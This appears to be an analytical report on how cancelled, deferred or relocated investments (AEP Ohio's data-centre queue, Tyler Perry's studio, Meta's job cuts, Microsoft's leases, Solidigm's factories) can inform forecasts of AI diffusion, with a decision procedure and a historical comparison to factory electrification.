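To stay in the queue, a developer had to request an engineering study of how to connect the project to the grid. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets the fee at $10,000 for the smallest projects it covers and $100,000 for those of 100 megawatts (MW) or more. The developer also had to own, lease or hold an option on the land, and state the location, the final demand and how quickly demand would grow. By the deadline in September 2025, AEP Ohio had received requests for 36 sites. The fees totalled at most $3.6 million, a trivial sum for 13 GW of data centres,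 yet more than half of the capacity in the original queue had dropped out. The requirement to control a site may have removed more projects than the fee did, but the published totals don't separate the two effects.

In a letter to customers that November, AEP Ohio (2025) said the studies had found that none of the 36 sites could get power until a new regional transmission line was ready, in about late 2031. It gave 4.4 GW of the projects a planning date of 2033, which depended on a second regional upgrade that nobody had yet designed.

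Developers then had 60 days to sign two documents or lose their place. The first was a letter of agreement promising to pay AEP Ohio's full construction costs if the developer cancelled the project, or delayed it by more than a year, before the power was due. The second was an electric service agreement lasting up to 12 years, with up to four years for demand to build up and eight years after that. It included a minimum charge of up to 85% of the contracted capacity. A data centre that asks for 1,000 MW therefore pays for at least 850 MW once it reaches full size (WYSU, 2025). Developers without both a strong credit rating and large cash reserves also had to post collateral worth half of the minimum charges for the whole contract.

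Leaving early is possible but saves almost nothing. A developer that takes the full four years to build up its demand can end the contract only after year nine and must then pay another three years of minimum charges, so it pays for the same 12 years as if it had stayed. The developer can reduce the bill by transferring as much as a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, if AEP Ohio finds one that qualifies.

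Developers signed for 5,642 MW on these terms. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks* gives the split as 4,842 MW in central Ohio and 800 MW elsewhere. Developers therefore signed for 49% of the capacity studied in central Ohio and 25% of the capacity studied outside it. The late power dates must have put off some developers, but they can't easily explain the lower share outside central Ohio, where every site had the earlier date of 2031. Only four sites were outside central Ohio, however, so one large project could account for the difference.

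AEP Ohio now reports almost 18 GW of data centres under contract. About two-thirds of this comes from agreements signed before the tariff took effect. The new terms do not apply to those agreements, so the total mixes commitments of different strength.

### Was the first figure ever real?

Ohio's manufacturers, who help pay for the grid through their electricity bills, say that AEP Ohio inflated the 30 GW from the start. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues in *Inflated Ohio Utility Load Forecasts Drive Electric Prices Higher* (2026) that nobody outside the company knows what it counted as a request, and that the queue may include enquiries from firms comparing locations. The association's president told The Marietta Times, in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, that the figure was meant for the media and that AEP Ohio had never used it in planning. According to the association's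 *Speculative Forecasts Drive Real Costs as Grid Expansion Accelerates* (2026), AEP Ohio has since called the projections "purely speculative".

AEP Ohio says the tariff worked as intended by filtering out speculative projects. So both sides agree that much of the 30 GW was never firm, but they disagree about whether the utility exaggerated the figure to get the tariff approved. On either account, the fall from 30 GW to 5.6 GW is mostly a change in what AEP Ohio was counting, and would be a poor measure of how far demand for data centres had fallen.

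The manufacturers have a stronger case against the forecasts that AEP Ohio's parent company, American Electric Power (AEP), sends to PJM, the regional grid operator. AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025) states that a project must have a signed letter or service agreement to be included. The same document includes 11.1 GW from the study requests, for which nobody could yet have signed anything. AEP calculated this as 85% of 13.0 GW, because 85% was the minimum charge. The same rule gives 4.8 GW for the contracts that developers later signed. AEP had previously counted 60% of requested capacity, so the switch to 85% alone added about 3.3 GW to the forecast.

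The manufacturers suggest multiplying the capacity at each stage by the share that usually reaches the next one. The Ohio figures give a first estimate that 43% of capacity moves from study to contract, though they cover only one utility in one year. No one yet knows how much of the contracted capacity developers will build.

AEP Ohio told the trade publication Utility Dive that it was changing its forecasts to count only signed contracts. Kowalski (2026), in *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills*, reports that the regulator's staff still found some double-counting of data centres in March 2026. Scioto Post's *PUCO Staff Confirms AEP Overstated Load Forecasts* reports that the double-counting was in a forecast AEP Ohio used to set customers' charges, and that the company accepted the staff's lower numbers.

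Both sides have money at stake. Utilities earn returns on the infrastructure they build, so they benefit from high forecasts. The manufacturers' energy group had joined Microsoft, Google and an Amazon subsidiary in backing a rival settlement, according to the regulator's announcement (PUCO, 2025). Demand can be growing even if the queue is inflated. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher who has long criticised exaggerated demand forecasts, compared measured electricity demand at four Ohio utilities from 2019 to 2026. He found significant growth only at AEP Ohio (Koomey, 2026, *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*).

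In October 2026, AEP reported that its contracts with large customers in all its states had risen 22% to 84 GW (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*), which suggests that the earlier drop to 5.6 GW was not a sign of a fading boom. Most of the increase came from a single 10.4 GW data centre in Ohio, almost twice the 5.6 GW that developers had signed for under the tariff by February.

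AEP's 84 GW total needs the same scrutiny as the original queue. Utility Dive reported that when the company-wide total was 56 GW earlier in the year, 36 GW of it was in Texas and rested on letters of agreement. In Ohio, a letter of agreement covers the cost of connecting the project, while the service agreement adds years of minimum charges. If the Texas letters work similarly, much of AEP's total is easier to abandon than the Ohio contracts. All of these figures also describe builders, so they don't measure how much other firms use AI.

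### What earnings calls add and miss

Remarks rank lowest, but they are plentiful and arrive every quarter. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) covers about 490,000 earnings calls by 5,198 listed US firms from 2000 to 2025. The researchers extracted every sentence containing words related to productivity, such as "efficiency". They then used a language model to classify each sentence by whether it was really about the firm's productivity, whether it involved AI, and whether it described the past, present or future.

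Almost none of executives' sentences about productivity mentioned AI before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but about 15% did by the end of 2025. About 95% of the sentences that mentioned AI were about future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of the others. Executives described productivity as rising in 95% of the AI sentences and 75% of the rest.

When nearly every executive who mentions AI predicts gains, the prediction does little to distinguish firms that will use AI heavily from firms that won't. Statements about past results would be more informative, because investors can check them against the accounts. An executive might say, for example, that AI cut the cost of handling claims by 10% last year. But executives' statements about AI were as forward-looking in 2025 as in 2023, when companies started talking about the technology in earnest.

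Another approach is to measure how technical the talk is. *Research in Commotion* (Soto 2025), a Federal Reserve Board working paper, introduces the AIR Index, short for AI research and development. Soto used a language model to turn each answer on an earnings call into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. He did the same for the abstracts of the most-cited computer science papers of the previous three years and averaged the resulting lists. A firm's score for the quarter is the average similarity between its answers and the papers. An answer about training a language model on the company's own data therefore raises the score more than one saying that AI is exciting.

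When a firm's score rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between firms, its capital spending growth rose by about 1% in the next quarter. The effect lasted about four quarters and was no longer significant by the fifth. Soto found similar effects using only data from before 2016 or before 2021, so the link between technical talk and spending predates ChatGPT. He found no significant effect on headcount or sales per employee, even three years later.

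The index thus helps somewhat to predict spending, but the effect is small compared with how far individual firms usually stray from their own plans. It also measures total capital spending, which may include a new warehouse unrelated to AI. The lack of an effect on productivity and employment could mean that the benefits take longer than three years or that the spending achieved little. Soto favours the first explanation, because firms often need time to reorganise around a new technology, but his results fit both. The index has some connection with diffusion, since industries where it rose more after ChatGPT's release also had more firms expecting to use AI in late 2024. This compares industries at one point in time, so it doesn't establish that the talk came first.

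The capital-spending scores of Jha and colleagues are probably more useful to an analyst looking for changed investment plans. An insurer that drops a call centre may never mention AI, in which case neither the St. Louis Fed's count nor the AIR Index would capture it.

Executives also avoid subjects that become awkward. After US voters rejected data centres in many local ballots in November 2026, utility executives stopped promoting their data-centre pipelines on their next earnings calls and talked instead about affordable electricity and good relations with incoming officials (Lutz 2026, *2026 Q3 earnings roundup*). A measure based on what they said would have fallen even if no utility had lost a contract.

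### Why cancellations are harder to observe than announcements

Firms publicise new buildings because an announcement can attract subsidies, staff and investors, but they rarely gain anything by announcing a decision not to build. In the US, a listed company has to disclose large write-downs and the end of major contracts, but a project it never started leaves almost nothing to write down. A $60 million call centre is also too small to matter to the shareholders of a large insurer. Private companies have to disclose even less.

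The AEP Ohio figures are unusual because they count projects that did not go ahead. They exist because the utility had to run a formal process and reported the result to its regulator. But they are totals, so they don't show who dropped out or why.

Some data centres that appear to have been cancelled are built elsewhere. Developers often propose the same data centre in several places to find the best deal, as Koomey told Kowalski. If a developer asks three utilities for power and builds at one site, a count of withdrawn requests will include two cancellations even though the full investment went ahead.

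The firms that do speak choose what to say, which can badly distort a collection of news stories. Suppose 40 insurers cancel call centres, 20 because of AI and 20 because of weak sales. Executives may be more willing to tell reporters about AI than about weak sales. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second explain themselves in public, a reader will find ten cancellations blamed on AI and two on weak sales. AI will seem to explain 83% of the cancellations when it explains 50%.

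Headlines can also mislead about the overall direction. T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026) notes that in early 2026 the press reported several cancelled data centres while contracted demand at the utility AEP doubled in about four months.

### Building a sample that does not consist of headlines

The remedy is to choose the projects before knowing their outcomes, and then follow all of them. For call centres, this might work as follows.

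1. Start from a complete register, such as every planning application for a call centre costing over $10 million in ten chosen states in one year. For data centres, a utility's list of study requests would serve. Don't add projects later because they made the news.

2. Record how far each project had got on a fixed date and what the firm would have lost by dropping it. Save a dated copy of the source and note the counting rule, since a change of rule can look like a change in investment, as it did when AEP went from 60% to 85%.

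3. Merge duplicates. Look for applications by the same firm, or its subsidiaries, for buildings of similar size in different places.

4. Check every project on a second fixed date, perhaps three years later, using building inspections, aerial photographs and company accounts. Classify it as built, deferred, cancelled, reallocated or unknown. The absence of news is not evidence of a cancellation.

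5. Contact a random sample of the unknown projects. Suppose that out of 200 projects, firms built 120 and confirmed that they had cancelled 20, which leaves 60 unknown. The analyst phones 15 of these and learns that firms cancelled nine. That suggests about 36 cancellations among the 60, and a total of 56 instead of 20. With only 15 calls, the true total could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 70, but even the low end is twice the number that the firms had confirmed.

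6. Collect evidence about the reasons for every decision, including decisions to build. Whoever classifies the reasons should not know whether AI later took over the calls, because that knowledge would make an AI explanation look more convincing.

7. Report the results by number of projects and by size. One Ohio data centre made up about two-thirds of the increase in AEP's contracts in October 2026, so a total in gigawatts can rise or fall sharply because of a single developer's decision.

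## Working out why an investment was cancelled, deferred or moved

A list of abandoned projects is of little use for forecasting AI diffusion without knowing why each firm gave up. Firms often have several reasons and seldom explain them in full. But different reasons lead to different behaviour, so an analyst can narrow them down by watching what the firm does next.

### Five explanations and a test for each

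| Explanation | What an outsider should see if it is right | What it implies about diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes the asset unnecessary | The firm does as much of the work as before, AI does a growing share of it, and the firm needs less of the old asset | AI is spreading |
| AI has disappointed | The firm ends or shrinks its AI projects and gives the work back to people or older software | AI is spreading more slowly than the firm expected |
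| The firm is waiting for better AI | It keeps testing AI, signs only short contracts, and buys soon after a better version comes out | Little use now, possibly fast growth later |
| AI spending has displaced other spending | AI spending rises by about as much as other spending falls, and the cuts include things AI could not replace | The firm is paying for AI, but may not be using it much |
| The cause is unrelated to AI | Similar firms with no use for AI make the same cuts, or the project returns once the obstacle has gone | Nothing |

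Suppose the insurer drops its $60 million call centre. To test whether AI has made the building unnecessary, an analyst needs to know how many calls the insurer receives and what share of them AI answers without human help. If the number of calls holds steady and AI's share rises, AI is probably the reason. If calls have fallen by a third because customers left, the insurer would have needed less space even without AI.

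Displaced spending can look very similar. The insurer might cancel the call centre and move the $60 million into AI software that detects fraudulent claims. Its AI spending would rise, but staff would still answer every call. If the insurer also cancelled a new car park, which software can't replace, that would suggest it cut both projects to free up money.

Waiting is the hardest explanation to confirm, because from outside it looks the same as a lack of interest in AI. Continued trials and a fixed date for a new decision are better evidence of waiting than the delay itself. A firm that abandons a trial may be disappointed with AI, or it may plan to try again with a later version.

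The two explanations at the top of the table have opposite implications, but a single decision can fit both. For example, the insurer might cancel an office for 200 staff who were going to check the answers its AI system gives to customers. It might issue the same press release whether it cancelled because the answers had become so accurate that nobody needed to check them or because so many were wrong that it had switched the system off.

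Suppose AI has a 25% chance of spreading through the industry within five years, or odds of 1 to 3. If the company cancelled the office because it was no longer needed, the cancellation has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the chance rises to 57%. If it cancelled because the AI disappointed, the ratio is one quarter and the chance falls to 8%. An analyst who considers the two explanations equally likely should average the two results, giving about 32%. That is close to the original 25%, so the analyst learns very little from the cancellation without knowing its cause, even though either cause would make it strong evidence.

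### What Tyler Perry planned and what he gave up

Tyler Perry's $800 million studio expansion is a useful case for these tests because he named AI as his reason for stopping it. According to Bisnow's *Tyler Perry Puts $800M Studio Project On Ice*, Perry had spent four years preparing to add 12 soundstages, the large indoor halls where crews build sets and film, to his Atlanta studio. That would have doubled the number it opened with in 2019. He also wanted a much bigger backlot, the outdoor area with permanent sets.

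OpenAI showed its first Sora videos on 15 February 2024. A week later, Tyler Perry told The Hollywood Reporter that the expansion of his Atlanta studio was "currently and indefinitely on hold". According to TheWrap's *Tyler Perry Halts $800 Million Expansion of Atlanta Studio*, he reasoned that he would no longer have to travel to locations, because a line of text could produce a snowy Colorado landscape or the surface of the moon.

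Perry had seen demonstrations of a product that the public could not use until December 2024. His decision therefore reflected what he expected AI to do, not a switch that film-makers had already made from soundstages to AI. Stopping also cost him little. The year before, he had bought 37.5 acres next to the studio for $8.4 million, about 1% of the planned investment, and he kept the land.

Later coverage made the decision sound firmer than it was. Sicurella (2026), in *Tyler Perry Studios adds virtual production-enabled soundstage*, writes that Perry said he would "ax" the expansion, but Perry's own words describe a deferral.

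### What has happened to the site since

In 2025 Perry's representatives asked the state of Georgia to review a plan for a "Tyler Perry Entertainment District" on roughly 38 acres beside the studio. The property data company CoStar reports that the district would have 1.3 million square feet of offices, shops, theatres and parking, and describes it as a shift away from soundstages. If so, this was a reallocation with little connection to AI, since the money would go into shops and theatres.

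But Perry may not have changed direction as much as this suggests. Bisnow's 2024 account of the expansion already included an entertainment district open to the public. The local development site Urbanize Atlanta describes the 2025 filing as a step towards a goal Perry had held for some time. He may simply have kept the part of the old plan that still looked profitable. Either way, the filing only requested a review, and he could drop it at little cost.

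For its next investment in filming, the studio announced in July 2026 that it was converting an existing soundstage into a virtual production stage, where actors perform in front of a wall of LED screens showing a computer-generated setting. Sicurella reports that the studio expected to open the stage by the end of the year. The studio's partner, Synapse Virtual Production, uses AI-supported tools to develop the look of a scene, capture real environments and revise digital objects.

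This purchase fits part of Perry's 2024 forecast. A film crew can use the LED wall to recreate Times Square without going there, which is close to what he said Sora would let him do. But the crew still needs a soundstage to put the wall in. LED walls replace trips and some built sets, and they could increase demand for soundstages by bringing outdoor scenes indoors. The technology also predates Sora, since the nearby Trilith Studios opened a similar stage in 2022.

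Tyler Perry plans to move to Puerto Rico in 2027, but a person close to his studio told Sicurella that the studio would not close or relocate (*Tyler Perry plans to relocate to Puerto Rico*, 2026).

### Were there already too many soundstages?

When Perry stopped, a studio owner had good reason to hesitate anyway. Film and television production was falling in Atlanta and across the United States, as Sicurella notes in her article on the new stage. Strikes by writers and actors had halted much of Hollywood for part of 2023, and streaming services were ordering fewer shows. FilmLA, which handles filming permits in Los Angeles, found that average occupancy of the soundstages it tracks there fell from about 90% in 2022 to 69% in 2023 and 63% in 2024.

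The largest drop in soundstage occupancy came in 2023, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen Sora. If AI video had caused the drop, occupancy should have fallen after film-makers started using it.

Reports from Georgia since then appear to conflict. WSB-TV's *Georgia film sector sees rise in production, spending* (2026) reports a slight increase in the number of productions in the year to June 2026. Three months later, Jones (2026), in *Georgia's film industry is in free fall*, described an industry that had "plummeted" from its golden era. Both can be right if production has recovered slightly from a very low level. A studio owner deciding whether to double its soundstages would care more about that level than the small recovery.

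Filmmakers have started using AI, but mostly for particular tasks. Perry told The Hollywood Reporter that he had used it in two films to avoid hours in ageing make-up. Netflix told investors in July 2025 that it had used generative AI for a scene of a collapsing building in the series *El Eternauta*, and that the work took about a tenth of the usual time. These uses reduce make-up and visual-effects work, but they are some way from replacing the soundstage on which the actors perform.

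### What the end of Sora shows

In March 2026 OpenAI decided to close Sora, the product that had alarmed Perry. The closure shows that OpenAI no longer thought Sora was worth the money and computing power it needed, and that a studio would have taken a risk by building its working methods around one supplier's product. It does not show that Perry had been fooled by a demonstration.

Other companies sell video generators, and film-makers can switch to them, so Sora's closure doesn't show that AI video failed. OpenAI also withdrew an investment when it closed Sora, so the same explanations apply to its decision. Customers may have been disappointed, or OpenAI may have had more profitable uses for its chips. If OpenAI moved the computing power from video to AI that writes software, one kind of AI spending displaced another.

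Perry's decision has at least two plausible causes, either of which might have been enough. AI probably influenced him, because he gave specific reasons and announced the halt within days of seeing the videos. Demand was also falling, which would have made it easier for AI to change his plans. The two causes will be easier to tell apart if production in Georgia recovers and Perry's existing stages fill up. If he then still refuses to build while making as many films as before, the evidence that AI caused the halt becomes much stronger. If he revives the expansion, he was probably responding to weak demand or had overestimated AI.

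### Meta's dropped second round of job cuts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, dropped a round of job cuts rather than a building. The tests still apply, because Meta planned to spend on AI instead of wages. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), an investigation by Katie Paul of Reuters, describes Project OT (Organisation Transformation), a plan that Meta's chief executive and his senior staff drew up in January 2026. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, with job cuts in May and November.

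On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November cuts. Meta went ahead with the first round the next day, cutting about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff. Outsiders learned of his decision only when Reuters published its investigation on 26 August, 14 weeks later.

The simplest explanation is that AI disappointed. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, writes that the AI "wasn't good enough". InternetUA sets out the evidence, which comes from Meta's internal data, in *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters investigation.

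| Measure at Meta | Change over a year |
|---|---|
| Changes to the company's code | +220% |
| New or updated features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical incidents and possible data leaks | +40% |
| Staff time spent fixing such problems | +70% |

Meta's staff and agents made more than three times as many code changes as the year before, but users got only about a third more features. AI use had spread widely inside the company but had only a modest effect on output, so Meta is a better example of disappointing impact than of failed diffusion.

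By a rough calculation, the results fell well short of the plan. If a team shrinks by 60%, the remaining staff must each do 2.5 times as much. If each person does 36% more, 74 people can do the work of 100, which allows a cut of about 26%. This assumes that Meta's staff numbers had held steady, that AI caused the whole increase and that features are a fair measure of output, none of which is certain. A 26% cut is far below 60% but close to what Meta had in mind for the whole company. One human-resources executive expected the total to match or exceed the cuts of around 25% that Meta had made three years earlier. On these figures alone, Meta could have cut more than 10% of its staff.

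Something else probably contributed, and there are two obvious candidates. Employees were in open revolt, partly because Meta had installed software that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train agents. Some investors were also asking what the company had gained from its heavy AI spending. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, notes that Reuters could not establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind.

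Meta had mixed motives for the original plan too. It told Reuters that Project OT was a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority areas, such as producing training data for AI. In the week of the May cuts it moved 7,000 people into AI roles, so it was hardly retreating from AI. If Meta revives the cuts once it has better agents, then Zuckerberg had deferred them, whereas hiring people for the work it had planned to automate would mean he had lost confidence in the plan.

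### Microsoft's leases and its exit from Nscale

In February 2025, the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled data-centre leases totalling a couple of hundred megawatts. A month later, it estimated that Microsoft had dropped about 2 GW of projects in the US and Europe over six months. Many investors took this as a sign that demand for AI was weakening. TD Cowen thought Microsoft had more capacity than its current forecast required, but also pointed to Microsoft's decision not to take on some additional model training for OpenAI.

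Microsoft's capital spending, including certain long leases, rose 63% from $21.4 billion in January to March 2025 to $34.9 billion in July to September, according to its quarterly results. Its total spending should have fallen if demand had been disappointing. TD Cowen found that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity Microsoft gave up, so a count of cancelled leases would have recorded as lost some data centres that other companies were renting.

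The later spending doesn't prove what Microsoft's managers believed in February, since they may have been doubtful then and changed their minds by the summer. Either way, the cancelled leases were a bad guide for outsiders forecasting what Microsoft would spend within the year, and the change in its work for OpenAI explained the cancellations better than a general fall in demand did.

Microsoft left a British data centre project in October 2026 because of a delay in connecting the site to the grid. The start-up Nscale was building the £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, with Microsoft as the main tenant. Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026) reports that the site cannot get power from the grid until the 2030s. Microsoft confirmed on 19 October that it had pulled out, according to Digital Journal's *Microsoft exits data centre deal in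 blow to UK AI ambitions* (2026).

Microsoft might leave a building that it could not power for years even if demand for AI were strong. It might also leave because it had started to doubt the demand and could use the lack of power as an excuse. We can tell which by checking whether it rents a similar amount of capacity somewhere with power. Until then, the lack of grid power is enough to explain the decision, so the exit should barely change a forecast about AI.

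### Solidigm's New York factories

Solidigm makes flash memory, the chips that store data in phones, computers and data centres. In December 2026 a spokesperson for New York's governor confirmed that the company had withdrawn plans for two factories in the town of Marcy. AiSeek's *Solidigm withdraws New York factory plan* (2026), an automated summary of Reuters and other reports, puts the initial investment at about $45 billion and the possible long-term total at $100 billion, neither of which Solidigm had spent.

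Two people familiar with the decision gave two reasons for it: the flash memory market was growing more slowly, and Solidigm's South Korean owner, SK hynix, could not get a US licence to send more chipmaking equipment to its factory in Dalian, China. The licence mattered because Solidigm had planned to pay for the New York factories partly with sales from Dalian. The governor's office blamed the Trump administration, its political opponent. SK hynix had not commented publicly.

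The licence has nothing to do with whether AI is useful. The slower market might be related, because data centres buy flash memory, but so do makers of phones and personal computers. Solidigm's sales to each type of customer would show which of them was buying less. If the US granted the licence and Solidigm still did not go ahead with the New York plan, the weak market was probably the more important reason.

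### Where the count of 47 projects came from

RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation, estimated that at least 47 US data-centre projects had run into trouble in 2026. The Financial Times published the figure on 18 October that year. According to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), a report for a South Korean news site, RegLayer counted large projects that developers had delayed or withdrawn, or that had failed to win approval.

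The definition changed as the story spread. The Yeshiva World's *AI BUILDOUT STUMBLES* (2026) described the projects as delayed or cancelled and credited "a new investigation", without naming RegLayer or the Financial Times. Three days later, Christian's *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (2026) named both but described all 47 as having "fallen through", which would lead readers to count every delayed project as cancelled.

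Delays are far more common than cancellations. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that Sightline Climate, which tracks energy projects, expected 30% to 50% of the large data centres due in 2026 to be late. In 2025, 26% of 110 projects were late, so frequent delays are normal even in a boom. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline's database contained only nine outright cancellations in February 2026.

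Other groups count only projects that met local opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 that opponents blocked or delayed in three months, worth about $130 billion. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the same group's figure for the following quarter. Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 472* (2026) cites a narrower count of cancellations by the news outlet Heatmap. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports figures from Relae, another tracker.

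| Who counted | Period | What the count includes | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegLayer | 2026 to mid-October | Large projects late, withdrawn or without approval | At least 47 |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Delays and cancellations over local opposition | At least 75 |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April to June 2026 | Delays and cancellations over local opposition | 45 |
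| Relae | July to September 2026 | Cancellations over local opposition | 16 |
| Heatmap | All of 2025 | Cancellations over local opposition | 25 |

Adding these numbers together could count the same project more than once. The trends also differ. Data Center Watch's figure fell by 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while Relae counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter, more than double the seven of a year earlier. Heatmap's count rose from two in 2023 to six in 2024, and then to 25.

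### Sorting the causes

Relae's figures give the clearest breakdown. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects, seven by refusing permission and four by banning data centres under zoning rules. Developers withdrew the other five. So at least 11 projects ended for reasons other than the developer's view of AI. The 16 projects were worth an estimated $64 billion, so a headline about their loss could raise alarm about AI investment.

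But Relae's breakdown can't be applied to RegLayer's 47 projects. Relae counts projects that ended because of community opposition, so local politics is bound to dominate its results. RegLayer's projects also faced power shortages and trouble raising money. A financing problem can spread to a customer. 정 gives the example of Anthropic, which may be able to end a $45 billion contract with Nscale if Nscale fails to finance a data centre in West Virginia or deliver it on time.

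None of these counts has a separate category for projects that found too few customers. A project without a tenant would probably appear as a withdrawal or a failure to raise money, and its developer might well prefer to blame local opposition. The five withdrawals in Relae's count are therefore the ones worth investigating. An analyst could check whether each developer had signed a tenant before it left and whether it then built elsewhere.

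Construction starts provide a rough check on whether these decisions, taken together, reflect falling demand. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported in October 2026 that developers were still starting new projects at a rapidly growing rate, which makes a general collapse in demand unlikely. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein thought only about 35% of planned US sites were feasible, but this may reflect unrealistic plans more than weak demand for AI. In Ohio, developers signed contracts for less than a fifth of the capacity they had first asked about.

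The 47 projects are best read as evidence of problems with permits, power and finance rather than of falling demand for AI. Those problems could still slow AI's spread by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. Checking for that effect requires other evidence, such as the price of renting AI chips.

### Why firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway

Chief executives have a reason to attribute job cuts to AI, which suggests they have a plan, rather than to weak sales or overhiring, which invite questions about their management. Companies that sell AI have a further reason, since saying that AI replaced their own staff advertises their products. And a company that needs to pay for AI servers can truthfully say it is cutting jobs "because of AI", even if no AI system does any of the work.

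Amazon's explanation for the 14,000 corporate job cuts it announced in October 2025 changed within two days. Its head of human resources first wrote to staff about the need to be leaner and called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. The chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and attributed them to the company's culture.

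Executives also seem more willing to credit AI in an interview than in a signed document. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that file notices of large layoffs whether technology such as AI was a cause. None of the firms that filed in the first few months said yes. Some of them may have understated AI's role to avoid attention, so their answers are not fully reliable.

Several kinds of evidence can expose a false explanation:

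- **Timing.** The AI system should have been in use, or at least on trial, before the cut. If the firm had already stopped hiring a year earlier, AI is an unlikely cause.
- **Purchases.** A firm that replaced 500 people with AI should be paying for it, either as a subscription or as computing power.
- **Location of the cuts.** They should fall on work the system can do. AI that drafts legal letters can't explain why a firm closed its warehouse.
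- **Replacements.** Job advertisements abroad, or new contracts with outsourcing companies, suggest that people still do the work somewhere else.
- **Competitors.** If rivals that barely use AI are cutting just as deeply, the whole industry probably has a problem with demand.

An executive can also give a sincere explanation that is wrong. A firm may cut staff because it expects AI to take over their work next year, before it has bought or started using any system. The cut is evidence of what managers expect, and should count for less than a system already doing the job.

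### A short decision procedure

1. Write down what the firm dropped, what it lost by stopping, and whether it cancelled the project or only deferred it.

2. Look for an outside obstacle, such as a refused permit, a late grid connection, a missing licence or a failed loan. If it would have stopped the project by itself, assume the cause is unrelated to AI and check again when the obstacle has gone.

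3. Find out whether demand was already falling, and whether similar firms with no use for AI made the same cut.

4. Ask who or what does the work now. If AI does a growing share of an undiminished workload, it has probably made the asset unnecessary. If the firm tried AI and went back to its old methods, AI has probably disappointed.

5. Check where the money went. A matching rise in AI spending suggests displacement, while continued trials and short contracts suggest waiting.

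6. Give each explanation a probability instead of choosing one, and set a date for looking at the evidence again.

The last step usually makes the change in the forecast smaller. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the insurer cancelled its office because AI made it unnecessary, and a 10% chance that it did so because AI disappointed. The other 70% covers explanations that, for simplicity, are assumed not to change the forecast. With the same invented figures as before, the chance that AI will spread through the industry is 0.2 × 57% + 0.1 × 8% + 0.7 × 25%, or about 30%, up from 25% before the cancellation.

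## Past technologies that investment anticipated

Most of the decisions firms have made about AI are too recent to check against outcomes, but for older technologies both the decisions and their outcomes are on record. The five cases below range from factory motors to cloud computing. A lead time is the time from a decision either to the halfway point, when the new technology had taken half of its market, or to when productivity or prices moved.

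Some of these investments were themselves adoption. A mill owner who bought an electric motor had already adopted electricity, so the purchase could predict only what other mills would do, or when output per worker would rise. A firm could decide to stop buying steam engines before it used anything new, so that decision could also predict the firm's own adoption. All five cases ended in a large change, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such investments happen without a large change following.

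### From one steam engine to a motor on each machine

A typical factory in 1880 ran on a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electricity replaced this arrangement in three stages. Owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. They then adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had a smaller motor turning a short shaft. In the last stage, unit drive, every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared.

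Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883. One of the earliest large commitments came ten years later, when the owners of a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, chose seventeen 65-horsepower motors from General Electric, although its bid was the most expensive. The mill was near a source of water power, but carrying that power to the machines mechanically had proved impractical. The mill therefore had a stronger reason to use electricity than most factories, which took decades to follow.

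Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* reports the power capacity used to drive machinery in US factories, using estimates by the economic historian Richard Du Boff.

| Year | Steam engines driving machines directly (million horsepower) | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Motors' share of all capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 5% |
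| 1909 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 25% |
| 1919 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 53% |
| 1929 | 6.9 | 33.8 | 78% |

Electric motors passed half of factory power capacity in about 1918, and manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster at almost the same time. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year over the next decade. Motors had already reached a quarter of capacity in 1909, but nobody could have worked out from that year's figures that the surge would come ten years later rather than three or thirty.

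The decline of steam was a much later signal. Steam capacity barely fell between 1909 and 1919, then dropped by 40% in the following decade. Owners had been adding electric motors while keeping their steam engines, so an analyst waiting for them to abandon steam would have seen this only after the halfway point, during the productivity surge. Orders for steam engines would have been even more misleading, because many factories bought them to generate their own electricity. Between 1899 and 1909, the steam capacity that manufacturers used for this purpose grew almost a hundredfold.

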